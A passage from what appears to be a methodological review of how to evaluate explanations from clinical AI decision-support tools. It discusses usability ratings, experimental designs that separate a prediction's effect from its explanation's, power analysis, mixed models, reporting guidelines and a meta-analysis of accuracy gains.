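| Trust | About 30 | Mostly rating scales |
| Perceived usefulness | 27 | Mostly rating scales |
| Task performance | 23 | Users' answers checked against the truth |
| Cognitive load | 20 | NASA-TLX in five studies, home-made questionnaires in nine |
| Speed | 12 | Timed in eight |
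| Satisfaction | 11 | Rating scales in all 11 |

The reviewers use "usefulness" to mean the user's own impression that the explanation helps, so it is labeled "perceived" in the table. The row for understanding is the most worrying, because comprehension is easy to test, yet only two studies used questionnaires to find out what users believed about how the system worked. Few researchers measured speed, which is even easier to test because it takes only a stopwatch.

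Comparing results across these studies is nearly impossible because most researchers wrote their own questions and almost none reused another study's. The reviewers also criticize standard forms such as the SUS for combining several properties into one number. Some researchers who used such forms ended up reporting the answers question by question.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend starting from the setting and proceeding in five steps:

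1. List the properties that matter for the medical task, the users and the purpose of the explanation. If in doubt, start with the purpose.
2. Check whether a suitable measure exists for each. If none does, develop and validate one, or use interviews.
3. Set aside whatever a computer can calculate or a log can record, so as not to spend clinicians' time on it.
4. Rank the rest by importance and cut the list to fit the time available. A clinician with five minutes cannot answer 20 questions.
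5. Check that what remains still answers the research question, and change the design if it does not.

They advise studying the model's capabilities or auditing it before testing it as decision support if nobody has established how well it performs. If only a few clinicians can take part, they recommend thorough interviews over a questionnaire because statistics from a handful of users are less informative. They also want results broken down by experience. That advice is sound, although with 16 participants a breakdown leaves groups too small to compare.

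### An eye-clinic dashboard and a kidney-clinic copilot

Leist and colleagues tested a system that shows patient records and retinal scans on one screen for people with diabetic eye disease or macular degeneration. One AI model outlines fluid and tissue layers on the scans, and others forecast how sharp the patient's vision will be up to a year ahead. A set of rules based on clinical guidelines recommends whether to inject a drug into the eye. Ten of the 11 ophthalmologists in the study completed the System Usability Scale (SUS). Their average score was 81.75 out of 100, which is good, and individual scores ranged from 62.5 to 95.

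Yet when deciding on therapy, all 11 worked out their own answer before looking at the recommendation, and they mostly ignored the forecast. A senior ophthalmologist compared the forecast to reading coffee grounds. Their caution about the recommendation was reasonable because it matched past decisions on whether to treat only about 60% of the time, though some mismatches may have arisen because patients postponed treatment. The doctors praised having the records and scans in one place. The score of 81.75 therefore largely reflects a well-arranged patient record, and does not show that ophthalmologists could use the AI's output or its explanations.

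Zhu and colleagues tested AICare, a copilot that predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year or whether a woman with a multiple pregnancy will give birth early. It plots the patient's risk across visits, lists the factors behind that risk with their weights, adds a summary written by a language model, and compares the patient with others. The 16 participants were 11 physicians, two nurses, two medical students and an intern. Each judged five archived cases with AICare and five with a static summary of the same kind of records, and about half started with AICare.

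AICare's average SUS score was 63.91, slightly below the usual benchmark. Staff at a regional hospital gave it 72.19, while those in two departments of a leading Beijing hospital gave it 56.00 and 55.00. The risk curve was the most popular feature, but several participants found it "messy" or "overwhelming" once they overlaid other measurements. An obstetrician wanted the risk at fixed points in pregnancy, such as 28 or 34 weeks, instead of general written advice.

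The SUS item scores do not appear to support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that many participants found the system needlessly complex and cumbersome. They base this conclusion on averages of 45 and 36 out of 100 for those two items after reversal. But the ten printed item averages have a mean of 57.2, which does not match the total of 63.91. The total comes to exactly 63.91 if the unfavourable items had not been reversed and one missing answer was counted as zero. In that case, the 36 means that participants mostly *disagreed* that the system was cumbersome. The complaints about clutter still stand because they come from the interviews.

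Participants reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX with AICare than without it (p = 0.023). The 12 with usable recordings were no faster, taking 118 seconds per case with AICare and 113 without it. For the eight participants in the accuracy analysis, 72.5% of assessments were correct with AICare and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). The comparison condition had no predictions or interactive charts, so the lower workload could have come from the prediction, the explanation or simply seeing laboratory values plotted over time.

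A lower workload is also not always a good sign. In the recordings, the three junior clinicians paged through the list of risk factors about half as often as the nine senior ones and inspected points on the risk curve less than a third as often. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the system giving juniors a structure to work with, but it could equally mean that the juniors were checking less.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

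Bergomi and colleagues compared three ways to explain predictions of whether a COVID-19 patient needed hospital care. Ten doctors in Pavia, Italy, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases, first watched a recorded video on how to read each display. Each doctor then saw ten real cases from their own hospital. For each case, a black-box model's prediction came with a SHAP chart and a small decision tree from AraucanaXAI, a method that builds the tree from examples similar to the patient. A second model, a Bayesian network, came with a diagram of how its variables depend on one another.

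For each explanation, the doctors rated two statements from 1 to 6, one on understandability (whether they grasped the explanation intuitively) and one on actionability (whether it helped them decide properly). SHAP scored highest on both and the Bayesian network lowest. The two ratings generally had correlations above 0.45, except for the decision tree, where the correlation was weak among emergency doctors (0.17) and less experienced doctors (0.27). This suggests that doctors can understand a decision tree without finding that it helps them decide.

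Preferences varied by specialty. Infectious-disease doctors chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation in 72% of cases, while emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. The emergency doctor who thought aloud liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts he already used. Preferences also varied between individual doctors. Two doctors rated each case independently, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three methods.

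SHAP also ranked first among the heart specialists whom Haas and colleagues interviewed in 2026. The researchers turned the Explanation Satisfaction Scale into open questions under seven headings, such as completeness and actionability, so they got reasons as well as a ranking. Fourteen of the 15 participants said the SHAP chart helped them understand the prediction, but seven were at some point unsure what it meant, more than for either of the other explanations. "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is," said one cardiologist. A short explanation from the interviewer cleared up most of the confusion, but doctors on a ward would not have that help.

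Nine participants responded favourably when asked what they could learn from the SHAP chart about the reliability of the prediction, even though a SHAP chart contains no information about reliability. Its bars add up in the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong. Ten participants also remarked that the chart agreed with their own clinical judgement, and such agreement is easy to mistake for accuracy.

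These preferences may not carry over to other users or formats. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 118 people in which counterfactual images beat two kinds of heat map on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Those participants were not medical experts, and they saw altered images, whereas the heart specialists saw tables of laboratory values. We can't tell from these two results whether doctors like counterfactuals less than lay people do or whether tables are a poor way to show them.

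Clinicians might also prefer something that none of these displays offers. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (November 2026), Mingels and Penders reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use and act on an output within their existing work, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. Asking clinicians to rank three technical explanations doesn't show whether they wanted a technical explanation at all.

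### What a good rating is worth

Usability tests matter mainly because an explanation cannot help a doctor who cannot read it. The two doctors in Bergomi and colleagues' think-aloud sessions often skipped the Bayesian network's diagram because they could not make sense of it. If a hospital had run a large experiment on that diagram and found no improvement in decisions, the result would not have shown whether the information in it was valuable, because hardly anyone would have taken it in. A few hours of think-aloud sessions beforehand would have saved the expense. Comprehension questions after an experiment are just as useful, since they can distinguish an explanation that doctors misread from one they read correctly but did not need.

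Usability tests can also show when an explanation has become too detailed. Ud Din and colleagues report on a breast-cancer study in which 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations. The clinicians found the fuller versions harder to understand, and their diagnoses became less accurate.

Ratings are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, even about usability. In another study that Ud Din and colleagues describe, researchers tested how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six types of AI output and found that the doctors often understood less than they thought. Ratings also partly reflect how plausible an explanation seems. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that whether an explanation contained what users expected was linked to their trust in the system, their confidence and how useful they judged the explanation to be. An explanation that repeats a doctor's first impression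 will tend to score well even when that impression is wrong.

Liking an explanation does not show that it improves decisions. Ud Din and colleagues found 22 imaging studies with explicit ratings of clinical utility, and 20 of them had positive results. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting the AI's errors, and just two of those had positive results. Satisfaction scores also do not measure how far clinicians move towards the AI's advice, as Hur and colleagues did for SHAP charts.

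The Pavia study shows that doctors' ratings of explanations can be a poor guide to their decisions. The doctors rated how well each explanation helped them to decide properly. Bergomi and colleagues had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and the doctors knew that some were. They still agreed with the prediction in 86% of their 100 case assessments. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%).

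For that figure, a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, and for some of those patients either decision would have been reasonable. The doctors also always saw the correct predictions first, which may have made them more likely to agree with the wrong ones. And because every doctor saw all three explanations before answering, with no prediction-only condition for comparison, we can't tell whether the explanations made them more willing to accept the errors.

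## Usefulness: how to design an experiment that measures it

Usefulness is a difference between two conditions, and the doctors in Pavia worked under only one of them:

usefulness = performance with prediction and explanation − performance with prediction only

Many researchers instead compare clinicians who see an AI's predictions and explanations with clinicians who have no AI. Without a prediction-only condition, this comparison can't separate the explanation's effect from the prediction's. Suppose doctors diagnose 75% of X-rays correctly on their own and 84% when the pneumonia software shows its score and a heat map. The nine-point gain is the combined effect of the score and the heat map. If doctors who see only the score also reach 84%, the heat map added nothing, and if they reach 86%, it made them less accurate.

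### Four ways to make the same diagnosis

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, collected the data needed to separate the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation. They enrolled 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada, 29 of whom finished, and gave each of them 25 brain MRI scans. Participants had to decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. They answered three times for each scan: first alone, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and finally after seeing a heat map of the regions behind that prediction.

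| Who decides | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 82.5% |
| AI alone | 88.0% |
| Surgeon with prediction | 87.7% |
| Surgeon with prediction and heat map | 88.5% |

The prediction raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points (p = 0.002). The heat map added another 0.8 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.35). If Jin and colleagues had not measured accuracy with the prediction alone, they would have found that "explainable AI" improved accuracy by 6.0 points, and most readers would have concluded that the explanation worked.

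The AI-alone figure answers a different question, which is whether the clinician adds anything to the software. A clinician and an AI achieve complementary performance when they do better together than either does alone:

accuracy of the pair > the higher of (accuracy of clinician, accuracy of AI)

Jin and colleagues concluded that their surgeons did not achieve it. The surgeons' final average accuracy was half a percentage point above the AI's, but with only 25 scans, that difference amounts to an eighth of a scan.

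Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked for complementary performance in earlier experiments with explained AI and found none in the eight they tabulated. One experiment, on hypoxemia (a lack of oxygen in the blood), measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher risk score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the explained AI, an improvement that still fell short of the 0.81 the AI scored by itself.

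Whether a doctor and an AI together can beat the AI alone depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose the AI is wrong on 15% of X-rays and the doctor on 20%, and the doctor always settles on one of the two answers. If the doctor is also wrong on every X-ray that the AI gets wrong, even a perfect choice between the two answers gives 85% accuracy, the same as the AI alone. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on only 3% of X-rays, so the best possible accuracy is 97%.

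Bansal and colleagues ran an experiment with an AI about as accurate as the participants, 1,626 lay people who judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered law-school admission questions. In every condition with AI help, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, a result called complementary performance. But explanations improved accuracy no more than showing the AI's confidence did, so complementary performance is not evidence that an explanation is useful. An explanation can also be useful without complementary performance. If a hospital requires a doctor to make the final decision, an explanation that raises doctors' accuracy from 80% to 83% is useful even when the AI alone would reach 85%.

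### Separating right advice from wrong advice

An average effect can hide a benefit on some patients and harm to others. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy. In any condition, the clinicians' accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = *p* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Writing this once with the explanation and once without it, and subtracting, gives the explanation's overall effect. The weights are the same both times because the predictions are the same:

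effect = *p* × (effect when the AI is right) + (1 − *p*) × (effect when the AI is wrong)

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the numbers needed for a worked example. In one of its two experiments, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them (*p* = 83.3%). Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw short written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4V to justify the predicted diagnosis, so its reasons supported wrong predictions as well as right ones.

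The table shows how far accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with the same people's judgements without AI.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.7 |
| Prediction with written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |
| Effect of the written reasons | +4.8 | −6.5 | +2.9 |

The bottom row comes from the formula:

0.833 × 4.8 + 0.167 × (−6.5) = 4.0 − 1.1 = 2.9

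The written reasons did more damage per wrong prediction than good per right one. They came out ahead only because right predictions were five times as common. The gain and the loss would balance at an AI accuracy of

6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 57.5%

Just above that point, whether the written reasons appear to help depends on the comparison. At an AI accuracy of 60%, people who used them would still be 0.3 points more accurate than people who saw only the prediction, but 0.4 points less accurate than people with no AI.

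This arithmetic assumes that the two conditional effects stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, but they probably would not. People may stop trusting an AI they notice is often wrong, and a weaker model makes mistakes on different, often easier, cases. The 2.9 points are also uncertain. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy when they compared the displays directly, although the extra harm from written reasons when the AI was wrong was significant (p = 0.035). The participants were also lay people, and the doctors in the companion experiment reacted differently.

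### Choosing the cases and the AI's errors

The formula also helps decide how often the AI in the experiment should be wrong. Jin and colleagues kept the error rate realistic by choosing 25 scans from a test set of 74 so that the proportions of right and wrong predictions for each tumour type were about the same as in the full set. This gives a fair average, but each surgeon saw only three wrong predictions, too few to show much about a heat map's effect when the AI is wrong.

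Other researchers add errors to the AI's advice on purpose, as in the Pavia study and the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues. An analyst can then estimate the effects of right and wrong advice separately and weight them by the accuracy expected in the hospital. These estimates may not hold in the hospital, though, because doctors who have noticed five errors in an hour will probably be more sceptical of the software's next suggestion than doctors who see one error a week.

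Researchers also enrich the sample, meaning they include a higher proportion of diseased cases than clinicians see in practice. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 cases, half of them cancers. Well under one in 100 women screened has cancer, so a sample with 250 cancers at the real rate would need tens of thousands of mammograms. Enrichment makes the study feasible, but readers may become quicker to suspect cancer, and the share of flagged cases that are cancer will be far higher than in a clinic.

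Kayser and colleagues started with 160 annotated X-rays and kept 80. They spread the AI's errors across the findings and dropped any X-ray on which one expert said the finding was definitely present and another said it was absent. The results may therefore not apply to X-rays like these, for which a doctor might most want a second opinion.

### Assigning doctors and ordering the cases

Kayser and colleagues used a within-subject design, in which every doctor works under every condition. Xu and colleagues instead gave each doctor only one condition, which is a between-subject design. They had eight groups, so their 153 primary care doctors came to only about 19 per group.

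Within-subject designs need fewer people because each doctor serves as their own comparison. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculated how many fewer a study comparing two kinds of heart-vessel scan would need. Eight readers who each read 134 cases both ways would have about the same chance of detecting a given difference as 20 readers split into two groups of ten, with 135 cases each.

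The drawback is that one condition can affect the next. A doctor who has just studied 20 heat maps may keep looking in the same places without them. Kayser and colleagues randomised the order of the conditions, imposed three-minute breaks and told participants that each condition used a different AI model, although the classifier was always the same. Order still affected at least the timing, as participants sped up over the session but slowed down at the start of each new condition. If the prediction-only X-rays had always come last, practice alone would have made it look as if explanations slowed participants down.

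A doctor who judges the same patient twice may remember the case. Researchers usually leave a gap of several weeks between the two judgments, called a washout period, in the hope that the doctor will forget. Kayser and colleagues didn't need one because no participant saw the same X-ray twice. They rotated the images across participants so that each image appeared equally often in every condition.

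Jin and colleagues instead had surgeons reconsider each scan immediately. This is quick, and it is sensitive to small effects because the same surgeon gives both answers about the same scan. But the surgeons had already answered twice by the time the heat map appeared, and some may have been reluctant to change their minds again. A third look might also improve an answer without any heat map. A comparison group that took the third look with nothing new on the screen would have shown whether it did. The result also applies most directly to software that shows its explanation only after the doctor has seen the prediction, whereas many systems show both at once.

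Xu and colleagues tested whether the order of human and AI judgements mattered. Half of the participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, then answered again after seeing it. The others answered with the suggestion visible from the start, then answered again with it hidden, so that both groups made two decisions per image. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders for either lay people or doctors.

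### Answers, participants and reference standards

The answer format determines what a doctor has to do to recover from bad advice. Xu and colleagues' lay participants chose between two diagnoses, so anyone who rejected a wrong prediction was automatically right. The primary care doctors had to type up to three diagnoses, helped by an auto-complete list of 445 skin diseases, so after rejecting a wrong prediction they still had to name the correct disease. Two members of the research team with medical expertise marked their answers.

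Free-text answers are closer to practice, but they can make a task so hard that harm is difficult to detect. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could not lower accuracy much from there, so a small drop on cases with wrong advice is weak evidence that doctors resisted it.

Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study rated only a single suggested finding. This task tests whether doctors can check a suggestion, but not whether the suggestion distracts them from something else on the X-ray.

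The word "clinician" covers people with very different skills. Kayser and colleagues, whose participants included medical students, screened volunteers with a quiz on three images. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), the "senior" clinicians had four to seven years of experience. The primary care doctors in Xu and colleagues' study had one to 25 years. A result from one of these groups may not hold for another, and readers need to know participants' years of experience and specialty to interpret a label such as "senior" or "expert".

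Volunteers are also unusual. Jin and colleagues contacted 236 eligible people to enrol their 35, and two thirds of those who described their attitude to AI were interested in it or excited by it. They also excluded anyone whose unaided accuracy was 55% or lower, to remove people who were guessing or lacked the expertise. This exclusion is reasonable, but it raises the average unaided accuracy, which tends to make the prediction's benefit look smaller. It affects the comparison between prediction and explanation less, because that comparison doesn't use unaided answers.

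To score answers, researchers need a reference standard, which is the diagnosis they treat as correct. Jin and colleagues took theirs from laboratory examination of the tumour tissue. Even so, they flagged a possible problem with one scan's label. With 25 scans, one wrong label can change a surgeon's score by four percentage points.

Chest X-rays seldom come with a definite correct answer, so Kayser and colleagues used the majority verdict of three radiologists, whose agreement was moderate (kappa between 0.45 and 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes such panels as a common solution and specifies that the experts should be separate from the readers in the study. The experts should ideally also judge the images before seeing the AI's output. Kayser and colleagues' radiologists saw each suggested finding when they judged whether it was present,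 which may have biased the reference answer towards the AI. The insulin experiment counted a dose as correct if it changed in the same direction as an expert panel's dose and came within 20% of it. This measures agreement with experts, but a patient's blood sugar might respond well to a dose the panel would not have chosen.

### Time, confidence and harm

Accuracy is rarely the only outcome that matters. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026), AI assistance modestly improved AUC and shortened reading times but did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy. AUC can rise while accuracy stays the same because the radiologists scored each case as well as deciding whether to recall the patient, and AUC depends on how well the scores rank the cases. If the scores improve but none of them crosses the recall threshold, no patient is treated differently.

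Time is easy to record. Kayser and colleagues measured it from when an X-ray appeared until the participant answered, and discarded the 5.1% of cases that took more than two minutes because the participant had probably been interrupted. Text and a heat map together added seven seconds per X-ray, so a doctor who reads 100 X-rays a day would lose 12 minutes.

Confidence is useful when it tracks accuracy. Xu and colleagues had participants rate their confidence in every decision and checked whether the more confident answers were more often right. If an explanation makes doctors equally confident in their right and wrong answers, they can no longer use their confidence to judge when to ask a colleague.

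Some errors are also more harmful than others. A missed melanoma can kill, whereas mistaking a harmless mole for melanoma causes worry and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy. Most of the accuracy that Xu and colleagues' lay participants gained from AI came from the harmless moles. According to the decomposition, the 2.9-point advantage of the written reasons would disappear if every error they caused were 3.7 times as harmful as every error they prevented. Researchers can better assess the consequences of errors by recording what doctors would do next. Xu and colleagues asked the primary care doctors whether they would refer the patient to a dermatologist, request a biopsy, do both or do neither.

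### Why doctors and cases both need random effects

Suppose ten doctors each judge 50 X-rays with a heat map and 50 without. Their 1,000 decisions are not independent, because a skilled doctor will be right on most X-rays and many doctors will misread the same hard X-ray. An analysis that ignores this will usually understate the uncertainty in its result.

The standard remedy is a mixed model, which in its simplest form is

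log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + effect of condition + doctor's skill + case's difficulty

The last two terms are random effects. The model treats the doctors and cases as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies, so the conclusion can extend to new doctors and patients. The US Food and Drug Administration often recommends these multi-reader multi-case studies, in which several readers judge many cases.

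In their simpler model, Kayser and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.056 for participants and 0.400 for images. If a typical participant is right about a typical image 70% of the time, a participant one standard deviation weaker would be right about that image 65% of the time. The typical participant would be right only 55% of the time about an image one standard deviation harder. The choice of images therefore mattered more than the choice of participants.

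Leaving out either random effect makes a study look cheaper than it is. Hillis and Schartz calculated how many cases five readers would need for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05 in the scan study:

| What the conclusion covers | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| New readers and new patients | 213 |
| New patients, but only these five readers | 126 |
| New readers, but only these patients | 166 |

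A model with both effects can still be too simple, because the benefit of an explanation may also differ from doctor to doctor. Hillis and Schartz include a separate term for this. Kayser and colleagues' model lets participants differ in skill but assumes that a given explanation affects them all equally on the log-odds scale. If heat maps help some participants and hurt others, the true uncertainty is larger than the model's estimate.

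### Why ten doctors are seldom enough

The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. Suppose *n* doctors each judge *m* cases with the prediction only and *m* different cases with the explanation added. Their accuracy *a* is about 80%. The explanation helps by three percentage points on average, but the benefit varies between doctors with a standard deviation *s* of five points. These numbers are invented but in line with the small effects in the experiments above. The standard error of the measured benefit is roughly

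SE = √[(*s*² + 2*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*) / *n*]

The *s*² term reflects real differences between doctors, and the other term reflects luck in which cases each doctor happens to get right. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. With ten doctors and 20 cases per condition,

SE = √[(0.0025 + 0.016) / 10] = 0.043

and 2.8 × 0.043 is 12 percentage points, four times the benefit the researchers are looking for.

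| Cases per doctor in each condition | Smallest effect ten doctors can reliably detect | Doctors needed to detect three points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 points | about 160 |
| 100 | 7 points | about 50 |
| Unlimited | 4 points | about 22 |

Even with unlimited cases, ten doctors would be too few, because the explanation might happen to help those ten unusually much or little. Harm from wrong advice is even harder to detect. If the AI is wrong on three of the 20 cases and doctors get about half of those right, a study with ten doctors could reliably detect only a change of about 36 percentage points or more in accuracy on those cases.

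Having doctors judge the same cases in both conditions can reduce these numbers, because much of the chance variation cancels out. This is why Hillis and Schartz's eight readers were enough in the scan study, though each had to read 134 cases twice and the target was a fairly large difference. Detecting half that difference would take roughly four times as much data. With only three readers, their program found no solution below 2,000 cases. They advise using at least four readers if the conclusion is to cover readers in general, and the Singapore mammography study cites that advice. However, using four readers does not guarantee adequate power.

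To estimate how many participants they needed, Kayser and colleagues ran four pilot studies and used the results to simulate the full experiment. They found that about 80 participants should be enough. The insulin experiment had eight clinicians and 40 patient records. It included the right three conditions (no AI, a plain dose recommendation, and a recommendation with an explanation), but eight clinicians are too few to detect an effect unless it is large.

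A finding of "no effect" is hard to interpret when the study is small. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, found 13 studies of how explanations changed performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. Some of the six may have missed a real benefit or harm. Hillis and Schartz recommend reporting a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data. In their pilot data, one type of scan outperformed the other by 0.044, with an interval from just below zero to 0.088. The result was not significant, but the interval included differences that would matter to patients. To show that an explanation adds nothing worthwhile, researchers have to set the smallest worthwhile benefit in advance and then obtain an interval entirely below it.

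### Preregistration and reporting guidelines

The more comparisons an experiment on explanations tests, the more likely it is to produce a false positive. Researchers can compare four displays, split the cases by whether the AI was right, split the doctors by seniority, and measure accuracy, time and confidence. If they run 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects exist, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result.

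Preregistration limits researchers' freedom to make choices after seeing the results. Before collecting data, they publish a dated plan that names the main comparison, sample size, analysis and rules for excluding participants. Exclusion rules need particular care in online studies. Xu and colleagues removed people who averaged less than ten seconds or more than five minutes per image, and Jin and colleagues removed people with low unaided accuracy. Both rules are defensible, but a researcher who set the cut-off after seeing the results could pick one that favored the result they wanted.

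In their preregistered study, Kayser and colleagues labelled the analyses of time, certainty and perceived usefulness as exploratory. When they repeated the main tests with a correction for multiple comparisons, some effects were no longer significant. The benefit of combining text and heat map when the explanation's quality matched that of the advice remained significant, so it deserves more confidence than the effects that did not.

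Two reporting guidelines cover later stages of testing. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, which is for small, early studies in live care, where the AI can affect what happens to patients. The checklist has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones, and emphasises safety and human factors, meaning how the system and its users affect one another. For example, researchers have to describe the intended users and how the system will fit into patients' care.

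*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general CONSORT checklist for randomised trials. Trialists have to state which version of the algorithm they used, what expertise its users needed and how its output contributed to decisions. They also have to report any analysis of the AI's errors or explain why they did none. That last item matters most for explanations, because an overall average doesn't show what happened when the advice was wrong.

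Neither guideline fits most of the experiments described here. Kayser, Jin, Xu and their colleagues all ran vignette studies, in which clinicians judge patient cases outside real care. Vignette studies should still use most of the guidelines' items.

An experiment can follow a reporting guideline and still be unable to measure usefulness. The guidelines specify what researchers should report but not which groups they should compare, so a trial of explained AI against no AI could satisfy every item. The experts behind DECIDE-AI considered an item on whether users can interpret the output but left it out because, according to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, a system's clinical value may not depend on interpretability. CONSORT-AI lists heat maps among the possible outputs of an AI system, so trialists should at least describe them.

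Reporting is already fairly good by these standards. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* reviewed 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the requirements, although only ten trials mentioned using the guideline. Researchers often left out the algorithm version and any reference to a study protocol. Readers need the version to tell whether a hospital's current software gives the explanations that the doctors in the trial saw, and they need the protocol to check whether the main comparison reported was the one the researchers had planned.

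## Do explanations improve diagnostic accuracy?

Adding an explanation to an AI's prediction improves people's accuracy only slightly on average, and possibly not at all. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. It compares explained AI with no AI (about 4,600 participants) and with the prediction alone (about 7,700 participants).

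Because the studies used different tasks, Haag converted every result to a common unit, the standardised mean difference:

standardised gain = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of participants' accuracy

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. If it is 10 percentage points, a standardised gain of 0.5 equals 5 percentage points.

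| Comparison | Standardised gain | 95% confidence interval | Gain if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 points |
| Explained AI against prediction only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 points |
| Explained AI against prediction only, without high-risk studies | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 | 0.7 points |
| Explained AI against prediction only, low-risk studies | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 points |

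Most of the benefit of explained AI therefore comes from the prediction. With a gain of 0.52, the average person with explained AI scores higher than about 70% of people with no AI. With a gain of 0.09, the average person with an explanation scores higher than about 54% of people who see only the prediction, where 50% would mean no difference. An experiment with two groups would need about 1,900 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, and recruiting that many doctors is hardly feasible.

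"Risk" in the table means risk of bias, the chance that flaws in a study's design or reporting distorted its result. Common flaws were an unclear method of assigning participants to groups and removing some of them after assignment. The gain from adding explanations to the prediction shrank as the risk of bias fell, from 0.28 in high-risk studies to 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not significant (p = 0.38). Haag's low-risk label was fairly generous, because it included studies whose only weakness was that they hadn't published a plan in advance.

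These figures are not estimates for doctors. Haag included any task with right and wrong answers, and the experiments the article discusses range from interpreting medical images to making investment decisions and detecting abusive online comments. Haag also excluded within-subject experiments, which are common in clinical research and include those of Jin and Kayser and their colleagues.

Reviews limited to medicine look more favourable. Among the imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 34 explicitly assessed how explanations affected decision-making. The effect was positive in 23, mixed in six, absent in four and negative in one. But this count gives a gain of half a point the same weight as a gain of ten, and many of the reviewed studies were small or had no formal comparison condition. The count is compatible with Haag's small average.

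### Early experiments with heat maps and X-rays

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, most of the neurosurgeons' gain in accuracy came from the AI's prediction and the heat map added very little, which fits the pooled result well.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, compared radiologists with physicians who work with chest X-rays but do not specialise in reading them. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, 106 radiologists and 117 other physicians were tested on eight X-rays. The non-specialists, who worked in fields such as emergency and internal medicine, were the ones who benefited from correct advice with an explanation.

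This result applies only to correct advice, as the paper's title indicates. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice will always look helpful when the advice is right. A hospital also needs to know how explanations affect clinicians when the advice is wrong. Gaube and colleagues called for research on how to present explanations to non-specialists without encouraging blind over-reliance.

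### Skin diagnosis by doctors, students and lay people

In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (2026), Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care doctors and 320 medical students to name skin diseases from photographs. Another 623 lay people sorted melanomas from harmless moles. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August, and the preprint gives detailed figures.

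Each doctor saw 12 photographs. Ten showed one of four diseases that doctors may recognise less reliably on dark skin: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease and cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer of immune cells in the skin. The other two came from a pool of 30 common conditions. On average, the AI was correct on 79% of the photographs.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays: the plain prediction, the written reasons from GPT-4V, a Grad-CAM heat map, or a set of similar photographs. The similar photographs always had the diagnosis that the AI had predicted, so they too supported the prediction even when it was wrong.

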